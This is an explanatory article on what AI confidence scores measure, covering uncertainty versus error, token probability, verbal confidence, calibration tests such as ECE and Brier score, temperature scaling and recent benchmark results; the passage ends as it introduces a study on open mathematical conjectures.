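# Distinguishing Uncertainty from Error: What a Confidence Score Can and Cannot Tell a User

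## Confidence, uncertainty and error

A confidence score is a number or phrase that a system attaches to its answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a plant-identification app might name a flower and print "92% match" beside it, or a chatbot might answer a tax question and add that it is fairly sure. The user has to decide whether to act on the answer, usually without seeing how the system produced the answer or the score.

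Everyday speech often blurs the differences between confidence, uncertainty and error. Confidence is how strongly an answerer, human or machine, backs one particular answer. Uncertainty depends on how many answers the answerer still considers possible and how evenly it spreads its support among them. Error is a mismatch between the answer and the facts, so a wrong answer is an error however sure the answerer was and however good its reasons were.

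*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference between confidence and uncertainty with the capital of France. Confidence is the probability that the answerer puts on Paris, while uncertainty depends on how the probability is spread over all the possible answers, including Lyon and Toulouse. Suppose Anna puts 60% on Paris and 40% on Lyon, while Ben puts 60% on Paris and splits the other 40% evenly among forty towns. They are equally confident in Paris, but Ben is more uncertain. Researchers often measure the spread by its entropy, which is minus the sum of p × ln p over the candidate answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. Anna's entropy is 0.67 and Ben's is 2.15. In practice nobody can list every possible answer, and the paper later treats confidence and uncertainty as simple opposites.

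The difference between uncertainty and error matters to users, and scientists who study measurement drew the distinction long ago. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the international rules for reporting measurements, describes measurement uncertainty in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. An earlier part of the same suite, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), calls error and uncertainty "completely different concepts" and gives two examples. A result can be very close to the true value even when its uncertainty is large, and an unrecognised effect adds to the error but not to the stated uncertainty.

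A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy shows how the unrecognised effect works. A cook weighs the same bag of flour ten times, gets readings within a gram of one another, and writes down the weight as good to about a gram. She has reported her doubt honestly and she is 20 grams out. Weighing the flour another ten times would not help her. (The comparison with question answering is imperfect, since a measurement misses by some amount, while an answer to a factual question is usually just right or wrong.)

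An answerer's confidence or uncertainty does not determine whether the answer is wrong. Reasonable confidence is based on the information the answerer has, which may leave out facts that make the answer wrong. A wrong answer also does not show that the answerer had doubts or should have had them.

### The four combinations

A commuter reads "platform 4" on the departure board, walks there and finds her train. She was both sure and right, which is so common that people rarely notice it.

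Before the 2016 US presidential election, many people were sure that Hillary Clinton would win, and they were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) notes that, speaking loosely, one might even say they "knew" she would win, until she lost. On the eve of the vote, their certainty felt the same as it would have if they had been right.

The same article retells the philosopher Colin Radford's 1966 example of someone who is unsure but right. Albert, taking a quiz on English history, is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. He thinks he doesn't know and is only guessing, but his answer, 1603, is correct. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Asked to choose between two ways of bringing on a sneeze, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly chose looking into sunlight, but it used phrases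 such as "not completely confident". A method that scores the wording therefore gave the answer a low score. Another method, which compares several answers to the same question, gave a high score because the answers agreed.

The remaining combination is unsure and wrong. Suppose a neighbour thinks the pharmacy opens on Sundays but suggests ringing first, and it turns out to be shut. Because the neighbour expressed doubt, a phone call is enough to catch the mistake. A confident error, meaning a wrong answer with a high confidence score, doesn't prompt the user to check.

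### Lucky guesses and reasonable mistakes

A person can get an answer right without knowing it. William, another character in the Stanford article, tosses a coin and feels certain of tails for no reason. If it lands tails, he was certain and right, but he still did not know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player, Dylan, who names the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck as the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks. He had a one in 32 chance of being right, and he was. When the dealer turns the card over, Dylan gains good evidence for a belief that was already true.

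Albert is harder to classify. Radford thought Albert knew the date, since he got most of the quiz right and had evidently learned the history at some point. Others reply that he had no justification for an answer he took for a guess. On either view, his hesitation was a poor guide to what was in his memory.

Strong grounds for a belief can still leave open that it is false. Philosophers call such grounds fallible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains. In a well-known case, Smith believes that her friend Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, Smith was there when Jones bought the latest one, and Jones gave her a lift in a Ford that morning. But Jones has recently sold the car and is driving a rental. Smith is wrong because she has not heard about the sale, and it would be odd to blame her for being sure.

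Language models can get into Smith's position when they see only part of a document. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a distribution agreement with a clause that obliges the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". The usual meaning of the word suggests that the distributor must also report a confusingly similar name. But another part of the contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in a particular exhibit, and the similar name is not among them. When asked whether the distributor must report the similar name, GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The case resembles that of the heavy kitchen scale, because nothing in the reporting clause hints that the word has a special meaning.

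Wu and Xiao also wrote test questions using invented company vocabularies and withheld the definitions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, got 4.2% of the questions wrong when words kept their usual meaning and 36.5% wrong when a familiar word had a new one. Supplying the definitions raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 70% to 97%. The exact rates deserve some caution because a model drafted the answer key and the questions were designed to catch this kind of mistake. They do not estimate how often a lawyer's chatbot goes wrong. The improvement to 97% is still good evidence that most of these errors came from the missing definitions.

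### A thousand scored answers

A system can make confident errors even when its scores are perfectly calibrated. In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and gives each answer one of three confidence scores.

| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

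The scores exactly match how often the answers are correct: 450 of the 500 answers scored 90% are correct, as are 180 of the 300 scored 60% and 70 of the 200 scored 35%. Still, the 50 wrong answers scored 90% make up one in six of the system's errors, and the 70 correct answers scored 35% make up a tenth of its correct answers.

A confidence score of 90% means that about 50 of the 500 answers should be wrong, so the 50 errors are not a fault in the scores. If all 500 answers had been right, 90% would have been too low. But because every answer has the same score, the user cannot use it to tell which 50 are wrong. She needs other information for that, such as the rest of the contract.

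### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the standard textbook account in *Speech and Language Processing*. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model first produces "Charles", and once that is part of the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word.

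A chapter from the publisher Manning contrasts greedy search, which always picks the most likely token, with random sampling, which draws a token according to the probabilities. Suppose "Charles" has a probability of 0.90 and "Alfred" 0.05. Greedy search always starts the answer with "Charles", while random sampling starts about one answer in twenty with "Alfred", and the model continues from there, perhaps to Alfred Russel Wallace. With random sampling, the same model can therefore answer the same question differently with nothing changed.

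These token probabilities are one input to confidence scores. They estimate which words are likely to follow a given text, and no step in generation checks the finished sentence against the facts. A model with a search tool has more text to work from, which often helps, but it still produces its answer token by token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none, including in models that reason or search.

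A model's probabilities are still related to its errors. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 exam-style questions. The model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. Average entropy was 0.844 for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones. These are averages over thousands of questions, so the model may still have been confident in some of its wrong answers.

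The link is weaker in what models write unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, with phrases like "I think", and 11.1% of their right ones. The other three quarters of the wrong answers were mostly plain statements, and very few were emphatic ones with words like "definitely".

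The same researchers then removed the key detail from each question, so that one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked what the question referred to or declined to answer. They answered the rest, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. Although the models had much less information, they hedged only slightly more of their wrong answers, 27% for the stripped questions against 22% for the full ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

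### Calibration, inconsistency and ignorance

A user trying to judge an answer will come across three further ideas, which are easy to confuse with one another.

A system is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are correct. The system with the thousand answers is perfectly calibrated, but finding out whether a real system is calibrated requires a record of its past answers.

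A system is inconsistent when it gives different answers to the same question, repeated or reworded. Inconsistency can expose an unreliable answer that looked reliable the first time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses rewording to separate errors that another phrasing corrects from errors that persist in every phrasing tried.

Ignorance means lacking the information needed to answer, whether or not the system shows it. A confident error need not come from ignorance. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that each of three small open models reliably answered correctly when asked directly. When the prompt around the same question changed, the models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty.

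## Finding out what a confidence score measures

Two apps can both show "90%" beside an answer but measure different things. One number may be the probability that a model gave to one word, and the other may be the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. Neither is itself the chance that the answer is right, although either may be a good guide to it. The user therefore needs to know how the system calculated the score.

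### A classifier's output probability

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one category from a fixed list, as the plant-identification app does with photographs. For each photo, the program computes a raw number, called a logit, for every plant on its list. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the list has only three plants, and the logits are 5 for comfrey, 2.2 for foxglove and 1.2 for mullein. Comfrey gets 92%, foxglove 6% and mullein 2%.

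The 92% measures how the program divides its support among the three plants on its list. If the photo shows borage, which isn't on the list, the three probabilities still add up to 100% and one of the plants still comes first.

The percentage also depends on the temperature, a constant by which developers often divide all the logits before applying softmax. With a temperature of 4, comfrey's score for the same photo falls from 92% to 53%, though comfrey still leads. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 1,000 questions with known answers to find the temperature at which the scores best matched accuracy. That temperature was 4.1, which means the unadjusted percentages were far too extreme.

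### Token probability

A language model's answer usually has several tokens, each with its own probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this product as the natural extension of a classifier's confidence to generated text. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.99 after it, the answer "Charles Darwin" scores 0.89.

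Long answers score low under this method because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60. To correct for length, researchers often take the geometric mean (here the tenth root of the product), which gives 0.95. Two apps could therefore show 60% and 95% for the same answer from the same model.

Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce an exact wording after the preceding text. Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.55, "Darwin" 0.40 and "Alfred Russel Wallace" 0.05. The model gives the correct person a total probability of 0.95, but the answer "Charles Darwin" scores only 0.55. The score can also be too high, because a popular misconception may be the most likely wording.

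An answer's token score depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text in front of them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, although the proportion of right answers was the same.

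Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single letter, but the score can still be calculated in two ways. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30 and the other letters 0.05 in total, with the remaining 0.65 on opening words such as "The". B's score is either 30%, its share of the total probability, or 86%, its share of the probability on letters. Researchers use the same name for both versions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that switching between them changed the expected calibration error (the average gap between score and accuracy) by 0.149 on average. In one case, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

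### The probability of "True"

Another method is to have the model review its own answer. The developer puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". This avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, since "Charles Darwin" and "Darwin" can both score highly.

The score measures how likely the word "True" is to come next. The review usually uses the same information as the original answer. In the distribution agreement with the unusual definition of "Trademarks", rereading the reporting clause would not supply the definition, so a wrong answer could easily pass.

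### Verbal confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The developer can ask for a percentage, or for a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and then convert the phrase to a number.

Verbal confidence is the only score phrased as an answer to the user's question, "How likely is this to be right?" But the model generates "90%" token by token, like the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The argument is based on how models learn, and developers can train a model specifically to state accurate probabilities. Without such training, the scores tend to cluster near the top of the range regardless of accuracy, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large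 Language Models* (2026) notes.

Kim and Kang tested the stated scores by giving models ready-made answers to rate. The models gave nearly the same confidence to a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Their ratings of a correct answer also changed with how it was written.

### Agreement among answers and among sources

A developer can also ask the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on, and group the answers by meaning. If seven answers are Darwin, however worded, and three are Wallace, Darwin scores 70%. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, uses the spread over all the groups.) The score measures how consistently the system gives an answer. A system that has learned a misconception may repeat it all ten times, which gives the wrong answer a score of 100%.

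An assistant with a search tool can count sources instead. Suppose it finds five web pages about the neighbourhood pharmacy, and four list it as open on Sundays. The assistant reports 80% agreement, which is the share of the pages it found that support the claim. But the hours on three of those four pages may have been copied from the other one before the pharmacy changed them. In that case, the fifth page, which the pharmacy updated last week, is better evidence than the other four combined.

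### What verbal confidence tracks

Most chatbot users can get only verbal confidence, the score a model states in its reply, so it matters what that score measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) tested whether verbal confidence follows the chance that an answer is right or the model's tendency to stick with it.

In the first stage, a model answered a multiple-choice question. A separate prompt then showed it the question and its answer, and it picked one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In some runs, it gave a number from 0 to 100 instead. Neither prompt mentioned the second stage, in which the model saw its answer once more and had to either commit, which would send the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which counted as "I don't know". Kumaran also recorded the token probability of each chosen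 option and adjusted it with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

Four models answered multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. The questions were factual ones from SimpleQA, with four options each, and science and mathematics ones from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. The table gives the AUROC for correctness, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

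| Model | SimpleQA, token probability | SimpleQA, verbal confidence | MMLU-Pro, token probability | MMLU-Pro, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence classes did in all eight comparisons, with values of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. The numerical ratings could be even less informative. On MMLU-Pro, 292 of Gemma 4's 296 readable ratings were 100, but only 60% of the 296 answers were right.

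Kumaran then calculated how well each score predicted the later decision to commit or abstain. The confidence classes predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight cases, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. For token probability, the typical difference was only 0.02. He concludes that verbal confidence is best understood as a sign of readiness to commit, though it carries some information about correctness.

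Kumaran considers a simpler explanation, in which verbal confidence is a rough estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, for example, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, because the ratings determine the decisions, but would predict correctness only as well as a rough estimate can. The same gap would therefore appear without any separate readiness to commit.

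To test this explanation, Kumaran used the adjusted token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. For each model and test, he fitted a straight line predicting verbal confidence from token probability, then examined the residuals, which are the differences between the actual ratings and the line. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model rated it 85%, the residual is 15 points. Kumaran reasons that if verbal confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness, the residuals are noise and should predict nothing. If it also reflects readiness to commit, they should predict the decision but not correctness.

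The residuals of the confidence classes predicted the decision in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median 0.49). He also ran the reverse analysis, removing from token probability whatever it shared with verbal confidence. What remained still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

This is good evidence that verbal confidence contains something linked to the decision and unrelated to correctness, though weaker evidence about what that something is. Kumaran's prediction for the simpler explanation holds if the noise enters only when the model reports its confidence. But a model might misjudge an answer and then use that misjudgement both to rate the answer and to decide whether to commit to it. The residuals would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, as he found, and "a mistaken estimate of correctness" would describe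 them just as accurately as "readiness to commit". A user has the same reason for caution under either explanation.

Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's internal activity predicted whether it would later abstain much better than whether its answer was correct. He trained simple classifiers on the activity just after the model had answered, before any prompt had offered the choice to abstain. The AUROC was 0.94 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness.

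### Models act on their confidence

In an earlier study, released in March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use confidence to guide what they do. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 four-option questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It abstained more often on questions where its token probability had been lower the first time. Question difficulty added little to the prediction of whether it would abstain.

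The correlation could have another cause, so the researchers intervened in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference from its activity on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The intervention gave it no new facts, and as it answered more questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

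In all four models the researchers analysed, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore influence whether a model answers without being a good guide to whether the answer is right. This limits what a chatbot's "I'm 95% sure" can add, because it may partly reflect the model's readiness to give the answer, and the user can already see that the model gave it.

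### Comparing verbal confidence with token probability

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour the confidence that models state in their answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. All were chat models trained on people's preferences among answers, which can distort the models' probabilities. On trivia, GPT-4's stated percentages had an expected calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for its probability of producing those answers. ChatGPT's figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Asking for several possible answers, with a probability for each, often improved calibration. On the science questions, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

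Many of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They were therefore comparing verbal confidence with agreement among ten answers, not token probabilities themselves. Verbal confidence generally did better, but the older Claude did worse with stated percentages on the science questions. ChatGPT's probability of "True", which the researchers also estimated by repeated sampling, had a larger error than agreement on all three sets.

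The 2026 results do not support a general rule in favour of either score. Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 small open models on five tests, with five versions of the prompt for each, and examined confidence most closely in five of the models. On MMLU-Pro, those five answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probability for the same answers. On the four easier tests, the two scores mostly differed little in calibration, and stated confidence was sometimes better. These models are much smaller than the ones Tian and colleagues tested, so the audit doesn't refute the 2023 finding, but it does show that we can't assume the finding holds for another model or a harder task.

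Even for the same set of answers, which confidence score performs better can depend on how researchers take the measurement. In Kim and Kang's comparison, verbal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability had an average of 0.568 when they measured it after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the preceding text changed which score was better calibrated.

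Models that reason step by step before answering complicate the comparison further. Kumaran tested four of them and again found that verbal confidence predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 cases. But token probability was no longer clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as verbal confidence did better in four of the seven cases where he could compare the two. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has often already determined what that answer will be, so the answer gets a probability near 1 even if the model expressed many doubts while reasoning.

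A model that gives poor verbal scores may still contain better information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which verbal confidence was close to chance while classifiers trained on the models' internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. An ordinary user has no access to that activity, but a supplier running its own model might.

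### Questions for the supplier

Someone who types "How sure are you?" into a chatbot knows that she is getting verbal confidence. If a product displays its own score, she has to ask whoever supplies it:

- How do you compute the score? "AI confidence" is not enough. The supplier should be able to say whether the number comes from token probabilities, the model's own statement, repeated answers or something else.
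- Does the score belong to the answer on my screen? A product might score a draft and then rewrite it. When Kim and Kang scored the official answer in place of the model's own, after the original prompt, the token score dropped by 0.458 on average.
- What answers could the system have given? This matters most for a classifier, which can only choose from its list.
- Have you adjusted the raw scores, and on what kind of questions? Kumaran's fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8 across four models and two tests, so an adjustment made for one job may not suit another.
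- Have you changed the model or the prompt since you tested the score? A new instruction can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.
- How did you decide which test answers were right? Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before choosing an option, but their grading program expected the answer at the start. Measured accuracy fell from 80% on average to 14%. Two better ways of extracting the answers from the same responses brought it back to 76% and 81%.
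- What happens when the system gives no usable score? With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B stated a readable number for only 0.2% of its answers on a test of film reviews. A supplier that leaves such cases out may be reporting on a small part of what the system does.
- How often have answers with this score turned out to be right? The reply should include the number of answers checked.

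## Checking whether the score matches past accuracy

The last question for the supplier, how often answers with a given score have been right, is about calibration. Anyone who has a record of the system's past answers and can find out which were right can check the supplier's reply, without knowing how the system computes its scores.

### Running the test

1. Collect past answers along with the scores that users saw. Take every answer from some period, or a random sample, since a collection of memorable cases will contain too many failures.
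2. Mark each answer right or wrong without looking at its score.
3. Sort the answers into groups with similar scores, such as 80–90% and 90–100%.
4. For each group, work out the mean score and the percentage of answers that were right.
5. Plot each group as a point, with its mean score along the bottom and its accuracy up the side.

The plot is a reliability diagram, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where score equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

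The hypothetical system with 1,000 answers passes this test because its three points are at 90%, 60% and 35% on both axes. Suppose its developer displays 99%, 85% and 60% beside the same answers to make the product look more assured. The first point would then fall 9 percentage points below the diagonal, and the other two would fall 25 below.

### ECE and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

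ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

Here b is a group, n_b is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. The ECE is 0 for the original scores and 0.17 for the inflated ones.

| Displayed score | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 85% | 300 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 200 | 35% | 0.25 | 0.050 |
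| All | 1,000 | 70% | | 0.170 |

ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so testers often also report the mean score minus the accuracy. Here, that is 87% minus 70%, or 17 points of overconfidence.

The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no groups:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The score of answer i, as a proportion, is p_i, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer scored 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. With the original scores, the three groups add 45, 72 and 45.5, and dividing their total by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.1625. The inflated scores raise it to 0.1978.

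A system minimizes its expected Brier score by stating the real chance that it is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Even perfectly calibrated scores have a Brier score above zero unless every score is 0% or 100%, because the measure also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE does not measure this separation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. Printing 70% beside all 1,000 answers would give an ECE of 0, although the user could not tell which answers were more likely to be right. The Brier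 score would rise from 0.1625 to 0.21.

### How the test can mislead

Accuracy measured on a small group of answers is unreliable. If n answers have an accuracy of a, the margin of error from chance alone is roughly 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n) either way, at the usual 95% level. At 90% accuracy, that is about 8 points with 50 answers, 5 points with 140, and 3 points with 500. The answers also have to come from different questions, because asking a system the same 50 questions three times gives 150 answers but much less information than asking 150 different questions.

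Chance also raises ECE, because gaps in either direction add to it. If a perfectly calibrated system is right 90% of the time and its answers are split into groups of 50, each group's accuracy will differ from its average confidence by about 3 percentage points on average, giving an ECE of about 0.03. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a version of ECE that squares the gaps and finds the same kind of bias, which becomes negligible only when there are few groups relative to the number of answers.

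Having too few groups can instead hide gaps, because those in opposite directions cancel out within a group. Suppose 100 answers are scored 91%, of which 99 are right, and another 100 are scored 99%, of which 91 are right. In a single group from 90% to 100%, the mean score and the accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero. With a separate group for each score, each gap is 8 points. If every gap runs in the same direction, as with the inflated scores, merging the groups makes no difference.

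There is no agreed way to draw the groups. Many testers use ten groups of equal width, which can leave the lower ones nearly empty when most scores are high. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers into each group and sets the number of groups by a formula, which gives 11 groups for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding groups as long as accuracy still rises from each group to the next. Two suppliers' ECEs are therefore comparable only if they grouped the answers in the same way. A supplier can also show how much its figure could vary by chance by repeatedly drawing a new sample from its test answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the error each time. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this 1,000 times for a smoothed form of the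 measure.

Mistakes in marking answers as right or wrong can change the measured ECE. A proof in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) implies that, if the confidence scores stay the same, wrongly marking 5% of the answers can shift the ECE by at most 0.05. That is a small shift for a system with an ECE of 0.40, but it could hide all the calibration error of a system with an ECE of 0.05.

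A low ECE can also come from an easy test. If a system answers 95% of the questions correctly and reports 100% confidence every time, its ECE is only 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this case, so a supplier should give the accuracy along with the ECE.

### Temperature scaling

When a test shows that scores are too high or too low, the developer can adjust them, usually by temperature scaling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that newer neural networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling, though simple, was often the most effective correction they tried.

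The developer divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature. In the plant example, this lowered comfrey's score from 92% to 53%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that classifiers are commonly overconfident, so the best temperature is usually above 1, which pulls the probabilities closer together. The options stay in the same order, so the system's answers don't change.

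A single temperature only partly corrects the inflated scores. If each score p is the probability that an answer is right, its log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.09 and converting back turns 99% into 90%, which matches that group's accuracy. But it turns 85% into 70%, when the accuracy is 60%, and 60% into 55%, when the accuracy is 35%. The ECE falls from 0.17 to 0.07. No temperature could bring the last group down to 35%, because the log-odds of 60% are positive and dividing them by any temperature leaves them positive, which keeps the score above 50%.

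With enough marked answers, the developer could replace each score with the measured accuracy of its group. That would restore the original 90%, 60% and 35% and bring the ECE back to 0, but it would not correct any of the answers.

Recalibration also cannot separate answers that start with the same score. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 rated 292 of 296 answers at 100. Temperature scaling would leave all of them at 100, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Replacing each score with the accuracy measured for that score would lower all 292 to the same number. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, cites earlier work in which methods such as temperature scaling often failed to make language models' confidence match their accuracy on factual questions.

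### Fifteen models on 200 questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a test of verbal confidence with 200 four-option questions. The researchers keep the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. There are 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book) and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question three times, and requested a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. All fifteen models date from 2025 or early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones.

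A system that guesses at random and always states 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Ten of the models did better and five did worse.

| Answerer | Right | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
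| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it has the lowest Brier score, but GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, has the lowest ECE of all. These small differences mean little because each model gave up to 600 responses to only 200 questions, so an accuracy of 76% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The difference between 0.07 and 0.34, however, is too large to be due to chance.

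The number of usable responses also varies, with GPT-5 Nano giving 488 out of 600. Most refusals across the test came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers say they scored a refusal as a random guess, at 25%, but the counts beside their results leave refusals out. This makes the figures for the models that refused most often harder to interpret.

Some models were underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, as if guessing, but were right far more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was heavily overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup, with most of its confidence scores either near 25% or above 80%.

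### One hundred open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave each one a probability of success and then worked on them until 1 September.

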